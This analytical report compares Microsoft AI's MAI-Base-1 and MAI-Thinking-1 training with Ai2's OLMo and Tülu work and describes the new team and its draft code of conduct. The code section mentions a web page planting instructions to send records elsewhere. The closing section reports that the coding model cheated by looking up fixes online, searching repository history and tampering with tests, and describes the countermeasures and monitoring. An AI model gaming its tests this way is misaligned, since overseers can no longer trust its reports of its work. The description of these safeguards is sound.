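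Suleyman welcomed the new hires on LinkedIn and praised Farhadi for leading Ai2 while it released more than 100 models in one year. He wrote that few language researchers are cited as often as Hajishirzi, and that Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer, had expanded the institute's operations and open-source work. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports no individual praise for Krishna, though it may have left some out.

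The reported praise doesn't mention any particular method, such as Olmix or the Tülu recipe. The number of releases from an institute reflects its management more than its research, and citations measure influence on other academics. So the post suggests that Suleyman wanted leaders with a record of finishing models, but it is poor evidence that he planned to use any of their techniques. GeekWire pointed to the group's skill in training models efficiently, but that was its own analysis.

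Farhadi, also on LinkedIn, said he joined to see what is possible when AI is "built from within a frontier ecosystem". He meant that Microsoft has data, a search engine, cloud computing, software and large corporate customers as well as a laboratory. Hilf, Ai2's chair, had said that Farhadi wanted to train models at the largest scale. Both reasons can be true, and Microsoft could offer both the ecosystem and the scale. But people are usually polite when they announce a new job, so Farhadi was unlikely to complain there about Ai2's budget.

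### Who runs the team

News reports describe the leadership differently. In March, Windows Central placed Farhadi under Suleyman, who reported to Nadella. In May, GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* still named Suleyman as the team's leader. By late August, GeekWire was calling Farhadi the team's head. In September, Herrera (2026) wrote in *Microsoft AI chief*, an interview for Fortune, that Suleyman leads AI model development at Microsoft.

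Farhadi probably runs the team and Suleyman the division above it, which would make these descriptions compatible. They do not explain how Farhadi shares technical decisions with Karén Simonyan, who became the team's chief scientist at its launch. Simonyan came to Microsoft with Suleyman in March 2024 from Inflection, the start-up Suleyman founded. The August article is the latest of these reports to mention Farhadi's job, so his position in December 2026 is less certain.

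Hajishirzi's and Krishna's duties are much less clear, because Microsoft's spokesperson did not say which of the former Ai2 staff worked on post-training.

### Farhadi's priorities in August 2026

Farhadi gave his fullest public account of the work in an interview with GeekWire, five months after he joined. He said that AI companies would now compete on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment at scale, more than on building larger models with higher benchmark scores. His team's priority was high-quality models, both general and specialised. The team had a long list of other things it thought it should do, but was setting many aside to concentrate on its main mission.

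He argued for specialised models on economic grounds, calling it "a no-brainer" to choose a narrow model that does a job as well as a large one "at a fraction of a cost". Suleyman had defended specialisation in November as a way to keep AI under control. Both are arguments for the same kind of product, but they would lead to different decisions if a general model became cheaper and better than the specialised ones.

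Microsoft describes its method as a "hill-climbing machine", which keeps improving a model within one field, and "frontier tuning", which adapts a model to one customer, as it is doing with the Mayo Clinic. Frontier tuning keeps that customer's private data and working methods out of the models that other customers use. Farhadi argued that a company's intellectual property includes how its people work as well as its data. A hospital's records, for example, may show the order in which its doctors rule out diagnoses, and a rival might value that as much as the records themselves.

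The emphasis on cost fits Farhadi's research, from one-bit weights to nested models. But Microsoft would have reason to emphasize cost whoever ran the team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stronger general models, so Microsoft benefits if customers care less about benchmark scores. It also pays to run AI for an enormous number of users. The interview is better evidence that Farhadi's interests suit Microsoft's business than that he changed its strategy.

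Farhadi said he was still "a big advocate of open source", but that the industry had changed since his time at Ai2, with more credible Western open models now and companies forming around them. He did not rule out an open release by Microsoft, but GeekWire found no sign of one in the near term. His opinion may not have changed since his February 2025 interview, but he now leads a team that doesn't release its models openly.

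When asked about AGI, Farhadi replied, "I don't understand what that means." Suleyman's founding post had explained superintelligence by comparing it with AGI. The difference may be a matter of taste, since Farhadi's stated goals are all things a customer could measure.

### A draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published draft rules for how MAI models should behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) presented the draft as a six-week public consultation. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models.

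Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a commentary for a firm that sells AI training, explains the order of authority in the code. The code itself ranks first, followed by the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model) and then the user's preferences. Suppose a bank lets a model read customer records but not change them. If a user asks the model to correct an address, it should refuse, because the bank's policy outranks the user. If the bank tells the model to hide its actions from auditors, it should also refuse, because the code outranks the bank. And if a web page contains an instruction to send the records elsewhere, the model should disregard it, because text that a model finds while working has no authority by default.

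The rules on human control include the following:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- It must not disguise the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors.
- Work that it does alone must have an agreed stopping point, and it needs new permission to continue or restart.
- With access to a computer system, it should use as few privileges as possible and tell people about lasting changes before it makes them.
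- It must fail at a task if succeeding would mean a significant violation of the code.

The draft also requires models to communicate in ways that people can understand, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft forbids help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as offensive cyber operations and violent or sexually explicit content.

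The rule about failing a task could become part of reinforcement learning. A developer could give no reward when a model reaches the right result by breaking a rule, much as Tülu 3's training gave no reward for a wrong answer. Detecting a broken rule is harder than comparing a number with the correct answer, though, because a program can't easily tell whether a model has hidden something from an auditor.

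All of this describes intended behaviour. Microsoft said in September that it was not yet using the document in training. It planned a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore can't explain how the models released earlier in 2026 behave. It calls itself a "north star" and does not guarantee how the models perform now. It also covers only MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft uses in its products.

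Work on the draft took five or six months, so it began around the time the three researchers arrived. None of these reports lists them as authors, and the main ideas were already in Suleyman's November 2025 post. In his interview with Herrera, Suleyman called on laboratories to tell responsible third parties what their models can do. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that other companies were discussing.

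### A departing manager's criticism

John Langford described the division very differently when he left Microsoft. He had helped found AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people within Microsoft Research. Its work included Fara, the web agent that the MolmoWeb team compared with its own. Microsoft moved the group into MAI in early September 2026. Two months later, in *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) wrote of MAI, "The core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research."

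He blamed the leaders who had come from Inflection, and he did not mention Farhadi, Hajishirzi or Krishna. He agreed that bigger models make better predictions, and that a business can forecast the return on size more easily than the return on research. But he objected that MAI had given up on research altogether, and wrote that he could not get new ideas used there or even seriously considered.

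One such idea was the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design he had worked on that feeds some of a model's internal results back into it. According to the summary of the paper in EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), models with one billion parameters did as well, or nearly as well, as ordinary transformers trained on about 50 per cent more tokens. Langford added that experiments at ByteDance suggest a variant might match a model twice its size. If these results held for large models, the design would save a great deal of money. But a model with a billion parameters is small, and MatFormer's experiments had the same limitation. A manager who wasn't hostile to research could still reasonably hesitate to risk a very expensive training run on such results.

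Langford saw the division from the inside, and his concessions to the other side make him more believable. But he spent only about two months there, as part of a merger his group had not agreed to, and he felt that MAI did not want them. He was also judging how the division treated his own projects. He wrote that the other founding leaders of AI Frontiers seemed to have reached a similar conclusion, and his account would be stronger if they confirmed this themselves.

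Microsoft Research updated its AI Frontiers web page on 14 September. According to EconoTimes, the page says that the laboratory has joined MAI and will continue its research on agents and models there, with Ece Kamar as its director. Microsoft published this more than seven weeks before Langford's post, so it was not a reply to him, although it is sometimes presented as one. It contradicts his statement that AI Frontiers is over, unless he meant only the original group. It doesn't address his claim about what MAI's leaders value.

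Suleyman's statements support Langford only in part. In November 2025 he wanted the team to be the best place in the world "to research and build AI". In June 2026, in an interview summarised by Jungco (2026) in *Microsoft AI CEO*, he said that Microsoft had to be "truly self-sufficient" and able to train its own models "at the absolute frontier". He called the seven models it had just announced, including the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, the "building blocks" of a superintelligence. He also stressed efficiency, and said that the team had deliberately emphasised code, mathematics, science and logic in training. Choosing training material so carefully is more than adding processors, though Langford may not count it as research.

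If Langford is right, some parts of the three researchers' records would be much more useful at MAI than others. He wrote that in a scaling-only organisation, most of the effort goes into obtaining, making and refining data. Hajishirzi and the OLMo team spent years on that, with microanneals, Olmix and the Tülu prompts, and Krishna built datasets from Visual Genome to PixMo. The OLMo 2 team's experience with loss spikes would also be useful, because a failed run costs more as models grow. New architectures would be the hardest to introduce, so MAI would have little use for Farhadi's best-known ideas, such as one-bit weights. He would then contribute mainly by choosing projects and leading people.

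If Langford's account is right, Microsoft's technical reports should describe fairly conventional networks and a great deal of work on data. But the Ai2 group also changed little in Olmo 3's design and much in its data, so people who think as that group did could equally produce the same pattern.

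## Microsoft's report on its base model, compared with OLMo

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 109-page technical report from June 2026, describes how the company built its first in-house reasoning model. Much of it covers MAI-Base-1, the base model Microsoft trained from scratch and then taught to reason. Langford's account and Ai2's record both point to an ordinary network and a great deal of work on data, so the details, dates and reference list matter more than this general approach.

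### A network with 512 experts in every second layer

MAI-Base-1 is a mixture of experts with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for each token. Microsoft rounds these figures to one trillion and 35 billion. The model has 78 layers. In every second layer, a router sends each token to 8 of 512 experts, and each of the other layers has a single feed-forward block for all tokens. OLMoE also used 8 experts per token but chose them from 64. It used almost a fifth of its parameters on each token, whereas MAI-Base-1 uses less than 4 per cent.

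The experts are on different chips, and sending tokens to them takes time. MAI-Base-1 therefore shortens each token's list of numbers from 6,656 to 3,072 before sending it, and restores the original length afterwards. The router still uses the full list to choose experts. Nvidia had already published this design. The attention pattern comes from Google's Gemma 3. Five out of six layers attend only to nearby tokens, which in MAI-Base-1 are the last 512. Olmo 3 restricts attention less, with three out of four layers limited to the last 4,096 tokens.

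Ai2 had found that a network's starting values could determine whether a run stayed stable, and Microsoft AI ran into a related problem. In a new network, attention does little more than average the tokens so far. The lists of numbers that represent the tokens become nearly alike, so the router sends too many tokens to the same experts. In one illustration, the busiest expert received almost four times its fair share. Microsoft set the output of attention to zero at the start so that attention would take effect gradually, which reduced the busiest expert's load to about 1.6 times its fair share. In the main run, the loss still jumped several times early on, mostly on code and when a few experts were overloaded. It recovered quickly each time, and Microsoft didn't skip any data or change the settings.

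### Thirty trillion tokens, more than half of them code

The table shows the data used to pre-train MAI-Base-1, according to Microsoft AI. A figure below 1 in the last column means the run did not use all the available text.

| Source | Share of the run (%) | Tokens used (trillions) | Unique tokens available (trillions) | Average uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6 | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
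| Other web text | 14.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Other PDFs | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| Other languages | 1.6 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |

The code alone has more than two and a half times as many tokens as Olmo 3's entire pre-training run. Most of it comes from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. The largest part, about 4.5 trillion tokens, is commits, or recorded changes to a program. Each example includes the files as they were before the change, but only the change counts towards the loss. This trains the model to edit existing programs, which is much of a coding agent's work.

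For general web text, Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion pages, removed unsuitable pages and duplicates, and dropped the worst 70 per cent of the English documents. It ended up with about 7.4 billion general English pages, including pages added from Common Crawl. Olmo 3's team started with far fewer documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering. The two totals are only roughly comparable because Microsoft put science and code pages into separate collections.

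Microsoft used no ready-made open training sets, whereas about 95 per cent of OLMo 2's pre-training tokens came from one. It also used no text written by language models in pre-training or mid-training, and tried to remove such text from the pages it collected. Microsoft says capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". OLMo 2's results suggest that excluding synthetic text hurts performance, since synthetic mathematics greatly raised that model's scores during mid-training.

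Other companies' models still influenced the data. Microsoft used Alibaba's Qwen models to help find near-duplicates and rate the quality of web pages about code. It also used language models to choose which passages of some pages to keep, but they could not add words. MAI-Base-1 uses OpenAI's tokeniser because it worked with Microsoft's existing tools, although tokenisers trained in-house had given somewhat better results.

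Microsoft has not released this data and, citing legal and competitive reasons among others, does not name all its datasets or suppliers.

### Testing changes on a ladder of models

Microsoft chose its designs with a scaling ladder, a family of models with the same proportions but increasing size. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest is slightly bigger than MAI-Base-1. To test a change, researchers train models of several sizes with it and compare them with the current design. All the models in a test get the same number of tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 for tests of network design. If the improvement persists at larger sizes, the change becomes part of the next ladder. MAI-Base-1 got about 865 tokens per active parameter, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

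A small difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Microsoft AI converts it into a difference in cost. Researchers first fit a curve to the results of the current design:

L = f(C) = A · C^(−α) + E

*L* is the loss and *C* the cost of training. *E* is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, while *A* and α describe the size of the rest and how quickly it falls. If a new design reaches a loss *L*′ at a cost *C*′, its efficiency gain is

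EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

where *f*⁻¹(*L*′) is the cost at which the current design would reach the same loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curve is *L* = 1/√*C* + 1. With 100 units of computing, the current design has a loss of 1.10 and a new design has a loss of 1.09. For the current design to reach 1.09, 1/√*C* must fall to 0.09, which takes about 123 units. The efficiency gain is therefore about 1.23, meaning that the current design would need about 23 per cent more computing to match the new one.

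Efficiency can be measured in arithmetic or in time, and the choice can change the result. Microsoft tried putting experts in every layer, including one shared expert that every token uses. The efficiency gain was 1.03 in arithmetic but only 0.82 in time, because the design ran more slowly on the company's chips. So Microsoft kept the alternating layers. It found that a shared expert gave little or no benefit in that layout, and OLMoE's researchers had found the same in theirs. With experts in every layer, though, the shared expert raised the gain in arithmetic from 0.94 to 1.03, so a finding about one layout may not carry over to another.

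More experts also helped. The efficiency gain over 256 experts was 1.19 with 512 and 1.35 with 1,024. Microsoft chose 512 as a compromise between quality and the cost of training and running the model.

The losses in these comparisons come from nearly 40 private tests, such as internal Microsoft code and commissioned solutions to advanced problems. A model does well if it gives a high probability to each token of the correct text. Code counts for half of the combined score, science and mathematics for 17.5 per cent each, general knowledge for 10 and other languages for 5. Olmix also measures the probability of correct answers, but Chen and colleagues gave each of their 52 tests equal weight. Microsoft's weights make the company's priorities explicit and help to explain why its search ended with so much code.

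MAI-Base-1 beat Kimi K2, a Chinese model of similar size, on four private tests, but lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters. On science text, for example, it scored 0.398 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 0.404 for Kimi K2 and 0.394 for DeepSeek. The tests come from the collection Microsoft used in development, so the comparison probably favours its own model. Microsoft AI did not include an Olmo model in the comparison.

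### Two data mixtures that changed places

Microsoft also describes a case in which smaller experiments pointed to the wrong data mixture. Microsoft AI compared two mixtures, one that was about half code and another with much more science, to learn how pre-training data affects later reinforcement learning on code and science. It trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens and kept everything else the same.

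In models with five billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture had given a lower loss than the code-heavy one on science text that was not in the training data. It also led early in the two large runs, but the curves crossed about midway and the code-heavy mixture finished ahead on science.

Microsoft's researchers found two sources that contained good science text but also many near-duplicates and little variety. These made up 11.8 per cent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 per cent of the other, or about 2.4 trillion tokens against 60 billion. The researchers hypothesise that the two sources helped the smaller model a great deal but helped less at larger scale. This is plausible, but they report no run in which they removed only those two sources, so other differences between the mixtures may have contributed. Since the mixtures' ranking changed partway through the large runs,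 the length of training may matter as much as the size of the model.

Few groups had the computing power to make this comparison. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, each run took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as OLMo 2 32B took. Together, the two runs took nearly as much computing as pre-training MAI-Base-1.

The result is consistent with Olmix, which found that tiny and larger models rank mixtures in nearly the same order, so some pairs can still switch places. Olmix's larger models also trained on only 100 billion tokens, 1/200 as many as Microsoft's, and a repetitive source has less time to do harm in such a short run. DataComp's ranking of methods for filtering images also changed with scale.

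Microsoft then paid more attention to how mixtures behave as models grow. It trained several thousand search models, all far larger than Olmix's, with between 760 million and four billion active parameters. It sorted its sources into about ten categories and alternated between adjusting the proportions within a category and the shares of whole categories. Freezing the proportions within a category resembles the shortcut in Olmix, but Microsoft AI does not cite Olmix for it.

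Finally, Microsoft trained a few of the best candidates with about 2.8 times as much compute, and the top candidate no longer changed with scale. This is encouraging, but MAI-Base-1 has almost nine times as many active parameters as the largest models used in the search.

### Repeated data and microanneals

Microsoft AI cites Olmix when it explains why no dataset may appear more than eight times in the mixture. Olmix supports setting a limit, but not a limit of eight. It tested limits between two and five, and its example of excessive repetition was a mixture that used the same code eight times. It also found that the limit strongly affects the result, because the search gave more weight to text about software development and less to literature as the limit was relaxed. Microsoft's looser limit may therefore have favoured its most useful sources, although the code in its mixture appeared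 only 2.2 times on average.

The two teams also handled repetition differently in their small test runs, which are too short to use up a source. Olmix adds the limit on repetition when it calculates the final mixture. Microsoft shrinks the sources in its ladder tests, so that a small model also trains on repeated data. If a full run would use a source of 300 billion tokens five times, a test one-hundredth as long would use only three billion of those tokens, also five times.

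Microsoft AI borrows most clearly from OLMo in mid-training, where it set the proportions within each category of data by running microanneals on single sources, a method for which it cites the OLMo 2 paper. This stage used 3.55 trillion tokens, of which 55 per cent were code, 35 per cent science and mathematics, and 10 per cent everything else. Unlike OLMo 2's developers, Microsoft added no new sources at this stage but selected the better parts of its pre-training data. From the PDFs, for example, it kept documents that contained analysis and reasoning, and dropped those that only stated facts.

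Microsoft also set stricter limits on sources that the model seemed to have memorised. For each source, it compared two checkpoints and measured how much of the improvement came from tokens with a loss below 0.01, which means a probability above 99 per cent. A large share suggests that the model is reciting the text or that the text is highly repetitive. Olmix applies the same fixed limit to all sources, so Microsoft's method is a useful refinement, but Microsoft reports no comparison that measures its benefit.

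Most of mid-training, 3.4 trillion tokens, used a context of about 65,000 tokens. The last 150 billion tokens extended the context to about 262,000, four times Olmo 3's limit. In smaller experiments, most of the improvement came in the first tenth of such an extension, which suggests that the training was adjusting skills the model already had.

### OLMo and MAI-Base-1 side by side

| | OLMo | MAI-Base-1 |
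|---|---|---|
| Active experts | 8 of 64 (OLMoE); Olmo 3 has none | 8 of 512, in every second layer |
| Where layers rescale numbers | after attention and feed-forward blocks (OLMo 2) | before and after |
| Rescaled queries and keys | yes (OLMo 2) | yes |
| Weight decay on embeddings | none (OLMo 2) | one-twentieth of the usual amount |
| Pre-training tokens | about 6 trillion (Olmo 3) | 30 trillion |
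| Ready-made open datasets | yes | no |
| Model-written text in mid-training | yes | no |
| Repetition | best web pages up to 7 times (Olmo 3) | at most 8 times for any dataset |
| Microanneals | yes | yes |
| Learning rate at the end | zero (OLMo 2) | 0.000001 |
| Training data released | yes | no |

Some of the similarities probably do not come from Ai2. Microsoft AI credits the rescaling of queries and keys to two papers from 2023, and Walsh and colleagues took most of their own remedies for instability from other laboratories. The match is closer for embeddings, where both teams concluded that ordinary weight decay was too strong.

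During pre-training, Microsoft lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, instead of the more common hundredth, because this gave better results after reinforcement learning. OLMo 2's developers lowered it to zero in mid-training and got large gains on the tests they used for base models. Microsoft's finding suggests that those tests may not indicate the best starting point for a reasoning model.

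### Whether the three arrived in time

Microsoft gives no start date for the run, but its figures allow an estimate of how long it took. Pre-training ran on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at about 20 per cent utilisation. That percentage needs care, because these chips can do more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, and the run used both. Microsoft AI measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. The training time is then

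t = (6 × 35 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹²) / (8,192 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.20)

or about 1.54 million seconds, which is 17.8 days. Against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, the answer would have been about nine days.

Two other figures support the longer estimate. Microsoft reports that 90 per cent of the run's time was productive and that it lost 51 hours. If those hours are the other 10 per cent, the whole run took 510 hours, or about 21 days, of which 19 were productive. The rule of six operations leaves out part of the arithmetic in attention, which may explain why 17.8 days is slightly too low. By the same formula, mid-training would have added a little over two days, or more if the long contexts slowed the chips. Olmo 3's team had lost about a fifth of its time, on a cluster with one-eighth as many processors.

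The training data has cut-offs of June 2025 for code, September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for PDFs and March 2026 for books and journals. If Microsoft was still collecting books in March, pre-training began that month at the earliest. A run that started on 1 March would have ended around 22 March, the day before GeekWire reported the hires, while one that started in April would have overlapped with their first weeks. But journals often carry a date later than the day they come out, so pre-training may have started earlier.

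Microsoft AI's report cites web pages accessed on 31 May and 1 June, so it was finished about ten weeks after the news of the hires. Mid-training came after pre-training, so the new hires could well have worked on it, and they had more time to influence the reinforcement learning that followed.

The three professors are far less likely to have designed the base model. MAI-Base-1 was the fifth major generation of its design, after several with 23 billion active parameters. Microsoft had trained one of its 23-billion models on 30 trillion tokens, which would take about 12 days on 8,192 chips at 20 per cent utilisation. The two runs that compared data mixtures would have taken about two weeks each on the 4,096 chips that Microsoft used for its second generation. Before those runs it had to build the training software and crawl the web, and afterwards it trained several thousand search models.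 All this and the final run could hardly fit into ten weeks. The network, the ladder and most of the data collection almost certainly came before the professors joined.

### Citations without named authors

The title page of Microsoft AI's report names only "The Microsoft AI Team" and gives a shared email address. The report has no contributor list or acknowledgements. Nothing in it connects Farhadi, Hajishirzi, Krishna or any other former Ai2 employee with a particular decision.

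The reference list runs to about twenty pages and includes at least eight works from Ai2. Besides OLMo 2 and Olmix, it has *Signal and Noise*, a 2025 paper on making tests of language models more reliable, which Microsoft cites in support of judging models by their loss. It also has FActScore, which checks the facts in long answers, and IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. Hajishirzi is an author of all five, and Farhadi of OLMo 2. The list also includes Tülu 3, of which Hajishirzi is the last author, RewardBench, a test of the reward models used in post-training, and Longformer, a 2020 paper on attention to nearby tokens. It does not include Olmo 3, OLMoE, Molmo, XNOR-Net, MatFormer or model soups. Ranjay Krishna is not in the list. The Krishna who co-wrote FActScore is Kalpesh Krishna.

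The citations show that Microsoft's writers knew Ai2's work, but they could have read it without hiring anyone from Ai2. The OLMo 2 paper had been public for more than a year by March 2026, and Olmix came out that February. The citations may also reflect who helped write the report more than who ran the experiments. Soldaini and Lo worked on both Ai2 papers and were at Microsoft by May, so they could have suggested the references or run the microanneals themselves.

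Resemblance is even weaker evidence. MAI-Base-1 does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers but applies the corrections to 32-bit copies of its weights. XNOR-Net used the same principle with one-bit weights, but Microsoft AI cites other researchers' work on mixed-precision training. Microsoft calls its training software YOLO, short for "You Only Launch Once". The name may refer to Farhadi's object detector of the same name, but the acronym was a popular joke long before, and Microsoft had used the software throughout the model's development.

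A simpler explanation for most of the similarities is that these methods were already common. Microsoft credits its network design largely to Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek, and its efficiency formula to earlier research on scaling. It cites RegMix, which is older than Olmix, for the method of predicting good data mixtures from small models. Any capable team could have arrived at a similar recipe from the published work.

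Ai2's more distinctive methods are missing from Microsoft's report. Microsoft does not describe Olmix's formula for predicting test results or its penalty for straying far from the natural proportions. Its account of mid-training also does not mention averaging the weights of several runs, which OLMo 2's developers did. These omissions don't prove that the former Ai2 staff had no part in the work, because they may have arrived too late to change the procedure or had good reasons not to. Microanneals are still the most likely direct contribution, since Microsoft used them to set the mid-training mixture at about the time the group was arriving.

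## Microsoft's report on reinforcement learning, compared with Tülu and Olmo 3

MAI-Base-1 could continue a text but could not yet work through a long problem or reliably do what a user asked. To turn it into MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models separately, one for science, mathematics and contest programming, one for writing software and using tools, and one for being helpful and safe. The team then fine-tuned a single model on answers from all three and finished with a short run of reinforcement learning.

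Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Think used the opposite order, starting with fine-tuning on example answers, many from other companies' models, and ending with reinforcement learning. Microsoft refused to use outside answers and had no reasoning model of its own to generate examples, so reinforcement learning had to come first. Its report also describes no DPO stage, while both of Ai2's recipes had one.

### Two changes to GRPO

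All three specialists trained with GRPO, which compares the reward for each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Microsoft divided the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Olmo 3's team had dropped this step because it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. The step matters less for Microsoft's models, because they trained only on questions that the model got right 10 to 80 per cent of the time. Within that range, if rewards are 0 or 1, the division multiplies the difference by between 2 and 3.3.

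The first change controls entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model that always gives one token a probability of 1 has an entropy of zero. Microsoft's target was about 0.3, the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. If entropy falls too low, the model gives nearly the same answer every time and GRPO has nothing to compare. If it rises too high, the model becomes too random to learn.

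Microsoft adjusts entropy through the limit on how much a token's probability can change. If ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, the allowed range is

1 − ε ≤ ρ ≤ 1/(1 − ε) + k

With ε = 0.6 and *k* = 0, ρ can lie between 0.4 and 2.5. After each training step, a program estimates the entropy and raises *k* by 0.25 if the entropy is below 0.3, or lowers it by 0.25 if the entropy is above 0.3. *k* must stay between 0 and 2.5, so the upper limit on ρ can reach 5. A token with a probability of 0.1 can then gain from reward until its probability reaches 0.5, instead of 0.25, so unusual reasoning steps have a better chance of becoming more common.

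Olmo 3's team had also set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, but at a fixed value. Microsoft credits separate limits to DAPO and to the French company Mistral. Shao and colleagues suspected that a tight upper limit strengthens a model's existing habits even when rewards are random. Microsoft's much wider limit probably reduces that bias, but Microsoft reports no run with random rewards to check this, whereas Ai2 reported one for RL-Zero.

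The second change, the outer clip, covers a case that GRPO's usual limit misses. GRPO takes the smaller of ρ*A* and its limited version, where *A* is the advantage. Suppose a token in a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, and its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.2. Then ρ is 200 and the smaller value is −200, so the limit has no effect, and this one token can cause a huge correction to the weights. Microsoft therefore caps ρ at 50 in every case, and a token above the cap no longer affects the correction.

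Large mismatches are more likely in Microsoft's set-up because some machines generate answers while others train, so an answer can come from a version of the model up to 40 corrections old. Microsoft reports that the outer clip reduced spikes in the gradient but gives no figures. By contrast, OLMo 2's developers published a spike score for each of their main remedies.

### Rewards and the choice of problems

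The total reward for an answer has three parts:

R = R_task + 0.5 · R_lang − 0.25 · R_len

For a mathematics problem, *R*_task depends on whether the final answer is right. *R*_lang starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for each non-English word in the reasoning. Microsoft added it because the model had begun to mix languages as its reasoning grew longer, and this tended to coincide with unstable training. *R*_len is the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the share of attempts at that question that succeed.

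Suppose a correct answer earns 1 for the task, contains 20 foreign words and uses half the permitted length. If 80 per cent of attempts succeed, the reward is 1 + 0.45 − 0.10 = 1.35. If only 10 per cent succeed, the length penalty shrinks to about 0.01 and the reward is 1.44. The model therefore loses little reward for reasoning at length about hard problems, but more for doing so on easy ones. Microsoft started training with a maximum length of about 8,000 tokens, doubled it four times to about 128,000, and dropped the length penalty at the last stage.

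To avoid using compute on questions the model can't learn from, the program first samples 16 answers to each question. Only if between one and 12 are right does it generate a group of 128, and it trains on the question only if 13 to 102 of those are right. Olmo 3's team discarded a group only when every answer had the same reward. Microsoft's early check uses little compute but is crude. A question that the model gets right 10 per cent of the time has an 18.5 per cent chance of producing no right answers in 16 attempts, so the check discards nearly a fifth of such questions, which are at the hard end of the range Microsoft wants.

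Microsoft had enough questions to discard some. It had more than five million for the science specialist, nearly 60 per cent of them in mathematics, as well as 160,000 contest programming problems. By comparison, Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts in its final stage. Microsoft took the questions from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competitions and suppliers. It used language models to extract the questions and answers from these documents and to rewrite most multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, since a model can guess the right option.

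Some questions had wrong answers listed. Microsoft checked a question when the strongest of four groups of solver models rarely reached the listed answer. A judge model compared that answer with the group's most common one, without labels showing which was which, and Microsoft dropped the question if the judge chose the group's answer. This removes many errors, but it can also remove questions whose listed answers are correct, if the solvers and the judge make the same mistake.

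### Reasoning with no examples to copy

Microsoft started with a short prompt, borrowed from DeepSeek, that asked the base model to think and then answer. The model's reasoning changed during training. One contest problem asked for the sum of three values of *k* at which a function reaches its minimum at exactly two positive points. An early version of the model guessed values from the numbers in the question and answered 704. A later version worked out four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512), ruled out 512 because it put one of the two points below zero, and gave the right answer, 240. Microsoft chose this example to illustrate the change, so it doesn't show how often the later model checked its work.

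Long runs sometimes collapsed, and going back to an earlier checkpoint often failed because the fault was already present in the weights. Microsoft's solution was self-distillation:

1. Save the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning.
2. Select about a million successful ones, mainly from the later stages.
3. Fine-tune a fresh mid-trained model on them.
4. Resume reinforcement learning from there.

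This also let Microsoft move the skill to a newer base model and filter out answers produced by cheating. Answers from several strong checkpoints worked better than answers from the last one alone, and a wider range of questions helped more than extra answers to the same questions. Including reasoning that ended in a wrong answer made little difference, much as Self-Instruct worked despite many faulty examples. Microsoft publishes no scores for these comparisons, so outsiders can't judge how large the differences were.

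RL-Zero is the three researchers' closest work to Microsoft's approach, but it depended on reasoning traces in its mid-training data. Microsoft says its own model learned to reason without any. MAI-Base-1 uses about five times as many parameters per token as RL-Zero's base model. Microsoft's mid-training also included more than a trillion tokens of science and mathematics, and its reinforcement learning lasted for many thousands of steps. Any of these could explain the difference. Microsoft's filters may also have missed some AI-written reasoning in web pages collected as late as September 2025.

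Microsoft's largest job was far beyond Ai2's means. It used 4,864 chips, with 4,096 generating answers and 768 doing the training, while the larger Olmo 3 Think had used 28 machines. Microsoft found that each doubling of the number of training steps raised scores by roughly the same amount. Ai2 stopped training Olmo 3.1 early for lack of computing time, so it missed any gains from further doublings.

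### Practice on real software projects

The coding specialist trained on problems from GitHub. Microsoft began with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, and narrowed them to 4.87 million that were linked to a reported issue and included tests. An AI agent tried to rebuild the project for each pull request so that it would run, and succeeded for 2.08 million. Further checks left 265,617 problems from 94,044 projects. In each problem, the model must change the code so that failing tests pass, without breaking any that already passed.

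The model found ways to cheat by looking up the original fix online, searching the project's stored history for it, or tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading, but it acknowledges some ways of cheating are hard to prevent. Another language model checks for suspicious behaviour, and people review what it flags.

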